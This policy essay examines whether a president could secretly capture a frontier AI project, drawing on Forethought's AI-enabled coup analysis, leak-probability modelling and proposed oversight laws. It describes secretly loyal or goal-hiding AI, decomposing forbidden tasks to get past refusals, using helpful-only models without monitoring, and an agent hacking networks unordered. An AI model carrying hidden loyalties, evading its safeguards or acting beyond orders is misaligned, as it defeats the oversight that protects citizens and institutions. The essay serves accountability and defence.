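Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed one classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems to a news site. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. Edward Snowden, another NSA contractor, said he went to reporters in 2013 partly because contractors had no protection if they complained internally. Prosecutors charged him that year, and he has lived in Russia since.

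Using the official channels first may not protect someone who later talks to the press. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, was among the first people to use the 1998 Act, according to a Salon commentary by a lawyer who represented him. He complained about waste and surveillance at the agency and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over his use of a computer, but by then he had lost his career.

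The uncleared engineer in form C has much less to fear from the Act, but it could still apply to her because it protects information "relating to the national defense" whether or not anyone has classified it. Courts usually expect the government to have kept the information closely guarded, though. A company's own records of how it trained a model may not meet that test, but they might if they include the government's instructions for attacking a foreign power grid. She could reduce the risk by telling a reporter whom the model obeys and leaving out how it carries out an attack, but the company could still fire her or sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

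## How much of the government's work on frontier AI is already secret?

In early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the US government was secretly building a frontier AI model. Most of the known secrecy concerns private companies' models, including how officials test them, who gets early access and how the military uses them. The White House and the companies announced most of these arrangements, so outsiders know that the arrangements exist but often not what they allow.

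### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, decides which models cross that threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share these assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn exactly why its model qualified.

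The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom it chooses together with officials. During that time, a few officials might be the only people outside the company who can use the model.

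One clause bars officials from using this part of the order to require licenses for new models. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House wrote on social media, according to PBS. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order described the NSA's choice of models too vaguely.

### A framework the public cannot read

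On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials planned to go over the final version with companies the next day. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

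A few details of the framework have come out. It explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes a passage that apparently describes the models covered as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed" the abilities of today's most advanced ones. If that is the definition, the framework covers more than the hacking ability the order's threshold was supposed to measure.

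Fortune (2026) reported that week that much of the AI industry was uninformed too. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed who had access to it among the questions outsiders couldn't answer. It isn't clear whether any member of Congress has read the framework.

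Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the group also wanted the names of participants and the legal authority for the program. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a little-known AI news site, summarizes the government's list of what it withheld:

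- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for properly classified information. So someone has apparently classified at least part of a document that the White House seemed to treat as unclassified in August. The Obama administration's order lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but they must involve a senior official and consider each document individually. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", which does not match any of that order's three levels of damage, though the wording may just be careless.

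No court appears to have ruled on these claims. The White House had apparently still not published the framework by early December. Democrats, who plan inquiries into AI companies, could subpoena it starting in January.

The framework's rules on "use" matter most for executive capture. Executive Order 14409 calls for use requirements when the government gets early access to a model, but the public cannot tell what they are. They might allow officials only to test the model during the 30 days, or also allow the NSA to use it against foreign networks. If the rules are loose, a president's staff might be able to use the model too.

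### Is cooperation really voluntary?

The government was vetting AI companies' customers before it had finished the framework. The withheld messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June. According to Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed the next day that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". Anthropic announced the same day that the Commerce Department had cleared it to release its Mythos 5 model to a small group of approved organizations.

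Anthropic had less choice, because earlier that month the government had used export controls to force its Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. These views are compatible, because the clause against licensing limits what officials can do under that part of the order but does not stop them from using export control law. A company can still decline to join the framework, though after June it might reasonably expect trouble for declining.

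### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He had already ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

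Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing media reports of the group's charter, lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. The group has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and other subjects. It will also reportedly consider whether the law should require AI companies to report hacking incidents and security breaches to the government.

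Some of its work is public. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The White House announced that each company had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and would aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord as concerning how companies control their models. An auditor could therefore follow it carefully without examining what government officials were doing with those models.

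The task force is supposed to coordinate policy, and there is no sign that it runs an AI model. But if it began directing a secret project, no inspector general would cover the White House's part, and Clayton could halt an inquiry into his own office's part.

### The government's testing center

The Commerce Department has a small center that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) does not name the officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the request is unconfirmed.

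The article also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, including its assessments of how safely particular models behave. Congress began asking why in August. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* claims that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, ordered the halt for national security reasons, but the website is minor and the claim needs better confirmation.

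The center still publishes some work. In October it helped publish ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Later that month the company Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test that it had developed with the center, and reported how about 30 frontier models performed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test. The public can still learn something about the center's methods from these releases, but the government no longer publishes its own findings about a particular company's model.

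Closer ties to the White House could help the center, which has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Critics fear that officials might soften or bury its findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to check, because there may be no written record of what White House staff asked for or changed. Those staff would also know things the public did not about a model's weaknesses, including whose orders it was most likely to obey.

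### Models on classified networks

The military and intelligence agencies already run commercial models on their classified networks. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, and said agencies working at the highest levels of classification were already using them. That summer the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. These arrangements are public, but outsiders know little about what officials ask the models to do.

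Training a model on classified data would go further, because the new weights could become secret. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing an unnamed defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models this way. The public does not know whether such training has begun. If it has, the companies' ordinary customers cannot see how the military versions differ from the ones they use.

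### Can a supplier refuse?

The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The executive branch usually decides for itself what is lawful, sometimes in a secret opinion like the one that cleared the National Security Council's work for the contras. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" is therefore agreeing to any use that government lawyers conclude is legal.

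After negotiations broke down, Hegseth announced in February 2026 that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He formally did so on 3 March under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal district court in California ruled for the company on the designation made under one of those laws. The court held that this designation violated the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

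On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. According to the government's evidence, Claude had declined to answer questions from one agency's researchers, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

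Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination, and called this "conclusion first and justification later". On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not ruled on it by early December.

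For now, a company can refuse a use, but the Pentagon can then shut it out of defense work, including work through other contractors. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since commanders need to know that their equipment will work. But the ruling gives other AI companies a strong reason to accept the government's terms, and a president who wanted to misuse a model would need only one willing supplier. Hegseth reportedly also threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He has apparently not done so, and no court has decided whether he could.

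A company may also have to refuse work before it knows what the work involves. During the case the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivering it. If Anthropic cannot change a delivered model, it probably cannot switch it off either. It would have to rely on the contract to prevent misuse, and a court might decline to enforce a contract for secret intelligence work.

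### Are the reasons for secrecy good enough?

The government has decent reasons to keep some of this secret. Test questions become less useful once they leak, because developers can train models on the answers, deliberately or not. Scale keeps its chemistry questions private for the same reason. The government says it compiled the lists of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing the partner lists could also show thieves where to look for a model that is unusually good at hacking.

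It is much harder to see why the framework's rules should be secret. An attacker would gain little from learning how long officials may keep a model, whether they may use it in operations, or who can approve an exception. According to Semafor, the organizations that wrote to the White House asked for "the parameters of the process", which need not include any test questions. Secrecy about legal authority is harder still to justify. The only record the government identified on that subject was the draft order from May, which it withheld partly as confidential legal advice. Lawyers' frank advice may deserve protection, but the administration could publish a short statement of its legal authority without revealing that advice.

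### Which form does each arrangement take?

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest public example of form A, in which the government runs the laboratory. Trump launched it openly in November 2025 to build AI systems for scientific research, using the national laboratories' computers and data. The table compares it with the other arrangements. The Super Intelligence Force is a policy committee, so it does not fit any of the forms.

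| Arrangement | Form | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | A | Trump announced it publicly | Whether a classified part is training a frontier model |
| Commercial models on classified networks | B | The companies announced their contracts | What officials use the models for |
| Training on classified data | B | One unnamed official described plans | Whether any training has begun |
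| NSA testing and early access | C | The order is public and the framework exists | Who takes part, and what officials may do with the models |
| Commerce Department testing | C | The center no longer publishes its assessments of particular models | What the White House receives from its staff |

The lack of evidence for a secret project is more reassuring about form A than about form C, because a new government model would be much harder to hide than a company's special version of an existing one. The framework might make a special version easier to hide, because it gives officials and AI companies a legitimate reason to exchange confidential messages about unreleased models. An engineer who noticed such messages could easily assume they were about testing.

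## Would advanced AI make capture easier?

Many of the secrets described so far came out because an insider, such as Edward Snowden, leaked them. A president who runs a secret project with a large staff has to worry that someone on the staff will do the same. If AI could do the staff's work, the president would have less reason to worry about leaks.

The argument that advanced AI makes executive capture easier has four premises:

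1. Secrecy limits knowledge of a project to people whom the president chooses and can dismiss.
2. What then restrains him is that these people may refuse to help or to keep quiet.
3. AI can do their work.
4. A few people with exclusive access to the strongest AI would gain an advantage over every check on them.

If the first three are true, a president could run a captured project with hardly anyone involved who might object. The fourth makes the project worth capturing, because he could use it against Congress, the courts or an election opponent.

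### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for the last two premises in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

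Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. Advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways.

The simplest case is singular loyalty to one person or office, which nobody has to hide. In one of Forethought's examples, a military rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. A president would have a respectable argument for this design because he is commander in chief. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that such robots would violate the intention of the Constitution, but he was not confident that its text forbids them.

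A secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else, is harder to build. The paper considers a company's chief executive the most likely culprit. He would first replace his researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until the company's AI was designing military equipment. In 2025 researchers could already train a model to hide a goal, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The paper warns that a leading company could eventually hide a loyalty much better, and that outside auditors with weaker AI would miss it.

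Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use of a model to increase his own productivity, and a president could demand it on national security grounds. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level AI, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

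Davidson gave an example on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, on the day the report came out. A leader who secretly diverted one percent of a project's computing power might have the equivalent of a million talented people planning how to seize power. That figure depends heavily on the comparison with the brain, and nobody knows how much computation such a system would need. But diverting one percent is worrying because it would be easy to hide.

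### A president's route to power

In Forethought's scenario for an executive coup, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, and gains exclusive personal access to its AI workforce. He uses the AI to help his party win landslides with carefully targeted messages, to watch the population, and to bring selective lawsuits against opponents. Then he launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with his own governing body.

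The scenario is meant as an illustration, and several of its steps would be difficult in the United States. Private companies own the leading AI laboratories, state and local officials run elections, and the president has no legal power to dissolve Congress. The beginning of the scenario is more plausible than the end. A president who used the AI only to read his opponents' email would still have captured the project, without overthrowing the government.

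On launch day, Davidson declined to give 80,000 Hours a percentage for the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States, saying any number would be made up. He said only that he was not confident the chance was below 1 percent. He later told AXRP 10 percent, which he called "very made up".

He reasoned that some of the conditions are fairly likely. A very small number of companies will probably develop superhuman AI, few effective checks limit their leaders, and the government could gain a lot of control over the technology if it tried. Other steps are less likely. Somebody has to decide to do something egregious, such as ordering that a secret loyalty be built into the AI, and the plan then has to work. He suggested two steps of about 40 percent each, which multiply to 16 percent, so his 10 percent estimate leaves some room for the other conditions to fail. He also wondered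 whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a president.

In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he again guessed about 10 percent for the United States, this time over 30 years. He put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at around 2 percent. He would not put a number on the next five years.

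These two figures are one researcher's hunches about a full seizure of power, including by companies. They don't measure the risk that a president captures a secret project. That risk could be higher, because capturing a project requires much less than seizing full power, or lower, because it excludes seizures by companies. The comparison is more useful than either figure because it shows that Davidson thinks AI would account for most of the danger.

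### Would only the president's own people know?

The first premise is formally false, because the president does not choose the congressional leaders who must be told about most secret programs, and he did not hire most of the career staff who work on them. But in practice he has a lot of influence over how many of these people learn about a program, because his officials choose the label that determines who must be told.

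The president's dependence on private suppliers is a bigger obstacle. He cannot fire a company's engineers, and in form C, where the company cooperates informally, they may have no clearances for him to revoke. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson gave this dependence as a reason to doubt that a government coup would be easy. If officials demanded odd restrictions on how a model behaved, the company would know, and it could use its bargaining power or go public. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a company can suffer for refusing, and a president can try another supplier. If a company were willing, only a few of its engineers might need to know about the restrictions.

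A single government project, form A, would fit the premise much better, because the government would employ or supervise nearly everyone who understood the most advanced AI. Forethought warns that outsiders could fall too far behind such a project to check its systems for secret loyalties. But form A would also be the hardest to hide from the committees that fund it, because of the cost of a new frontier model. The easiest arrangement to hide is therefore the one that involves the most people the president cannot dismiss.

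A president may not need much secrecy to get AI that is loyal to him. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a company's chief executive would have to hide that kind of loyalty, while a president could argue for it in public and defeat his opponents politically. Secrecy is more useful for keeping access to a model exclusive. If Congress and the press knew how capable the model was and who was using it, they could demand access too, or at least try to stop him.

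### Would insiders refuse or talk?

Soldiers' refusal to support coups has been an important protection in democracies. According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but militaries rarely even attempt one in mature democracies. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. He cited the scholar Naunihal Singh, who argues that most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and so join whichever side they think will win, which makes their expectations of each other important. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them, and if nobody contradicts them, soldiers soon join because they think the coup will succeed.

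Someone who won't openly refuse an order may still tell a reporter about it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would quickly come out. If N people know the secret for t years, and each has a chance p of exposing it in any year, the chance that it comes out is

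1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody leaks in a given year, so one minus that term is the chance that somebody does. The formula treats this second chance as a constant yearly rate of exposure and uses it to calculate the chance of at least one leak over t years.

He estimated p from three scandals, and his estimates ranged from about 4 to about 245 in a million per person per year. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to a secret kept for five years.

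| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest leak rate | Chance at the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

*Correction* (Grimes 2016) fixes an error that affects only cases in which the number of people changes over time. The formula above is unaffected because it assumes a constant number.

The table rests on very little data. The three scandals were the internet surveillance that Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes did not know how many people knew each secret, so he used staff totals. For the surveillance program he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. This lowers his estimate of the leak rate.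 But he could only study secrets that came out, which raises the estimate, and nobody can tell which error is larger. He also assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

The formula also has a flaw that the correction did not address. It caps expected leaks at one per unit of time, however many people know, so the result depends on whether time is measured in weeks or years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes reused his lowest leak rate, converted to weeks, without collecting new data. He found that a conspiracy of 2.1 million telecommunications workers would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 20 weeks. The same calculation in years gives three years. For 100,000 people over five years, switching to weeks raises the chance of exposure from 81 percent to about 86 percent, but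 for 100 people it makes almost no difference.

The contra operation is a useful test of Grimes's model. If 100 people had known about the operation, the model would put the chance of exposure within two years at less than 0.1 percent with the lowest leak rate and about 5 percent with the highest. But it was exposed in about two years, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a plane. Grimes left out discoveries by outsiders, so his figures for small groups could greatly understate the risk of exposure. He also assumed that a single leak is enough to end a conspiracy, but newspapers reported on the White House's work for the contras more than a year before that work ended.

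The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but one pattern in them probably holds. For small groups, the chance of a leak is roughly proportional to the number of people who know. A president who could run a project with 100 informed people instead of 1,000 would cut that chance to about a tenth, if those 100 were no more likely to leak than the rest. He would presumably keep the most loyal people, which would reduce the chance further. Ordinary secrecy already limits how many people know, as it did on the Manhattan Project.

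### Can AI do their work?

AI can already replace some of the people who might object. Suppose a president wants to know what 500 opponents are planning. Human analysts reading the opponents' messages would see whose they were. A model could read the messages and send a summary to one aide. Davidson said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that systems available at the time could probably do a lot of surveillance and monitoring, so this kind of misuse does not require superhuman AI.

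Replacing everyone else is much harder. Davidson thinks undetectable secret loyalties would more or less require AI to do most AI research, and many of the coups he worries about require robots that can match soldiers on the ground. He noted that AI was much better at coding and research than at controlling robots. AI has improved quickly since then, especially at programming, so researchers look easier to replace than soldiers.

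Davidson told AXRP that an automated military would probably involve hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment, rather than one model running identical robots, with contractors and security staff looking for flaws. Making all of these systems secretly obey one person might be too difficult. But a plotter might need only 10 percent of the force to obey him if the rest had instructions to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

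AI can also refuse harmful requests, and companies train their models to do so. Davidson hopes governments will use AI that follows the law and reports suspicious orders. Such systems could be harder to intimidate than people, who have careers and families to think about. If so, replacing officials with AI would make capture more difficult.

A president would have ways around a model's refusals. Companies make "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the usual safety training, to test what the models can do. In April 2025, Davidson told 80,000 Hours he had the impression that staff at some leading companies could get hold of one fairly easily and use it without monitoring. An official who obtained such a version would face no refusals. With an ordinary version, he could split a forbidden task into small, innocent-looking requests. A model that saw only one request at a time might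 miss a purpose that an engineer who saw the whole project could recognize.

Whether AI replaces human conscience or strengthens it therefore depends on who controls its training. In form A, the government would control it. In the other two forms, the company would have more say, at least until it delivered a copy it could no longer change.

AI systems may also do things that nobody ordered. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued that this should frighten plotters, because an AI trained to hide its loyalty to a plotter might also be hiding goals of its own. Even a plotter who is 95 percent sure of the AI's loyalty is taking a one in twenty chance of handing power to the AI. Davidson agreed that this would make a worried plotter hesitate. But he expects many leaders to use AI widely without worrying much, and a president who wrongly trusted his AI could carry out a coup before discovering the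 mistake.

Unreliable AI could also expose a secret project. If an agent broke into an outside company's network without orders, it might leave traces that could be found by the company's security staff, who do not answer to the president. For an AI project, this would be the closest equivalent to Nicaraguan soldiers shooting down the plane, though the investigators might not be able to tell who had been using the agent.

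### Would exclusive access defeat every check?

A president with an AI model only slightly better than everyone else's would not have much of an advantage. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies' models were fairly similar in April 2025. If rivals stay only a few months apart, congressional staff, journalists and opposition lawyers can study budgets, contracts and court filings with AI nearly as good as the president's. The 30 days of early access in the government's voluntary framework would not be a decisive lead either.

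Forethought expects that to change once AI can do AI research. The first project to automate this research could speed up its own progress, turning a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. Rising costs could also leave fewer companies in the race. Both predictions are reasonable, but competitors might automate their research at nearly the same time, and the need for chips to run experiments could limit the speedup.

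The more chips a secret AI project needs, the harder it is for a president to hide. A few hundred officials could make heavy use of an existing model with computing that is cheap and easy to conceal, but running millions of superhuman AI planners would probably take far more. A project small enough to hide might therefore be too small to overwhelm everyone else, unless the AI became efficient enough to do a great deal with one percent of a data center.

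Better AI might help a president find a committee member's weak spot or a loophole in a spending law. It could also help him prepare advertisements against every member of a committee, like those that Oliver North's fundraiser bought against Representative Michael Barnes. But AI does not give him legal authority he lacks. It cannot vote in the Senate or sign a court order, and police officers and civil servants still have to decide whether to obey him.

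As Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast, a president's opponents could not install their own AI on the military's robots, even if it were equally good, because the government controls the machines. Once a president had enough automated force that obeyed only him, Congress could lose even with better lawyers and better AI.

Speed may be the greatest danger. Davidson said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the risk of an AI-enabled coup will probably emerge and be resolved within four years, which could fall between two presidential elections. Congress waited more than two years for Don McGahn's testimony and more than eight months for the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. If AI progress became much faster, a model could be several generations out of date before an inquiry into it finished.

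The claim about "every check" is too strong for the AI of 2026, and it may stay too strong as long as several companies compete and people still carry out the orders. Capture requires much less, because a president only has to make sure the few people who could stop the project don't find out in time. Better AI would help him do this with fewer accomplices.

### What if the government stays out?

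Keeping the government away from frontier AI would leave the same advantage with the companies. Their leaders have exclusive access to new models by default, whereas a president has to obtain it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees and builds a huge industrial base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which neutralize key military and government officials.

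Davidson thinks a chief executive would face a harder technical problem than a president, because he would have to keep secret the loyalty of any AI he supplied to the army. If somebody kept a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could expose him. A chief executive also has no claim to command soldiers. But he is not subject to the spending laws, inspectors general and reporting rules that at least formally bind a president, and a company can keep information from the public without classifying it.

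A foreign government could also steal the weights and run the model without the company's safeguards or monitoring. It would not necessarily have exclusive access, because the company would still have its own copy. Forethought accepts that a single well-protected project could make theft harder and reduce the pressure to race, but recommends against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

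Davidson told AXRP that a central project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the situation at the time, when almost nothing constrained the companies or stopped a president from demanding models without safeguards. He thought several regulated projects would be safer still, because each company's AI could check the others' for secret loyalties. If two companies supplied the army, for example, one company's system could control a robot and the other's could shut it down.

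The danger of theft is a good reason to keep the weights and the instructions for an attack from the public. It is a much weaker reason to hide the project from a few legislators and auditors of different parties, who could learn what the model was doing without holding a copy of it. Telling them would give foreign spies a few more people to recruit, but a spy who learned that a president's office was using the model against his opponents would gain damaging information without obtaining the model.

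## What rules could keep a classified AI project accountable?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some kind of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Officials would probably design it hurriedly in response to a crisis, using whatever plan already existed. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* therefore calls for someone to write a plan now that spreads power among several institutions. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for moving fast and warns that the race with China has already begun, concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

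### An order in a project without rules

Suppose the government has a secret model for defending power grids and attacking foreign ones, and a president's aide wants to know what a rival candidate is planning. The aide has an account on a version of the model without safety training. He asks it to search the candidate's messages, which an intelligence agency collected while monitoring foreigners, and list anything that would embarrass her.

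The model completes the task within the hour. The company that built it sees nothing, because its contract bars it from keeping any data, as many government AI contracts do. The aide then deletes the session. Officials have truthfully told eight members of Congress that the project protects the grid, but only the aide and the president know what else it was used for that afternoon.

### A founding law with an expiry date

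Congress could create the project by statute, name its purpose and forbid using it for anyone's political gain. Forethought's report on coups recommends such a ban for any centralized project, and the group's later policy list adds a sunset clause, which sets a date for the law to expire. A named purpose would stop the aide from claiming that a vague mandate covered his request.

If the project's authority expired every two years, the president would need majorities in both chambers of Congress to renew it, and it would end if Congress did nothing.

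The president could still let the project lapse and move the model to another agency, and Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorization expires. The law would therefore have to cut off spending, name who takes custody of the weights, and keep the ban on political use in force after everything else expired. Renewal can also become routine. Congress renewed the 2008 surveillance law challenged in *Clapper* in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

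The first version of the law would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote. Congress would have the most leverage in form A, where the government runs the laboratory, because the president would be asking for tens of billions of dollars. For the other forms, Forethought suggests using the annual defense and intelligence bills.

A president might also sign the law and then call parts of it an unconstitutional limit on the commander in chief. That argument would be weak against a ban on using a congressionally funded system to spy on American candidates. It would be stronger against a rule about which foreign targets he may attack, so Congress would be wise to concentrate its bans on domestic use.

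### A board that has to approve each step

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project's engineers would need the board's approval before training a large model, refining it, using it internally, or connecting it to new systems or data. Each time, they would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. In 1945, by contrast, four physicists advised the committee that reported to the president on the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding.

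Her examples are two nuclear safety bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can come from one party. If an AI board had the same makeup and a supermajority meant four votes, the president's party could not approve a model alone.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed the board mainly to prevent accidents and leaves the concentration of power outside her paper's scope. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of how officials used it. A model that reliably obeyed the president's office could therefore pass every checkpoint. The rule on new connections might catch the aide, since someone would have to ask the board before linking a power-grid model to a store of intercepted messages. Congress could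 also tell the board to consider whom a model obeys.

A president could fire the board's members. Trump fired a nuclear regulatory commissioner in June 2025, and since *Slaughter* courts would probably strike down a law that allowed such firings only for misconduct. Congress could instead make the firings less useful by requiring four votes from confirmed members for any approval and barring acting members. A president who fired the whole board would then have no lawful way to deploy the next model until the Senate confirmed replacements, though he could keep using the last model the board had approved.

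The same proposal would let any engineer briefly halt a training run, but longer halts would need approval from more senior people. It would also send urgent warnings about a model to the president and project staff. The warning system would resemble one from 1959 that cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Warning the president makes sense if the model is out of control, but a congressional committee also needs the warning in case the president's office is misusing the model.

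### Experts who work for Congress

Senator Jay Rockefeller had nobody to help him evaluate the surveillance program he heard about in 2003. Forethought's policy list includes bringing technical experts to Congress through fellowships, reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (defunded in 1995), and helping GAO audit AI in national security agencies.

Experts would be much more useful if they had their own accounts on the model. Forethought's coup report recommends that trusted outsiders, including legislators from more than one party, get the same level of access as the head of state. Congressional staff could then test the model themselves by sending it illegal orders that appeared to come from the president's office, instead of relying on officials to report how it responded.

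The executive could refuse to clear the experts, or give them a better-behaved version of the model. A digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them, would help with the second problem. The coup report suggests taking one right after training and saving it in several places. Staff could then check that the model they tested was the one officials used, provided they could inspect the officials' actual system. To discourage the executive from refusing clearances, Congress could cut off the project's funding whenever its experts had no access.

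### Who else should be able to use it?

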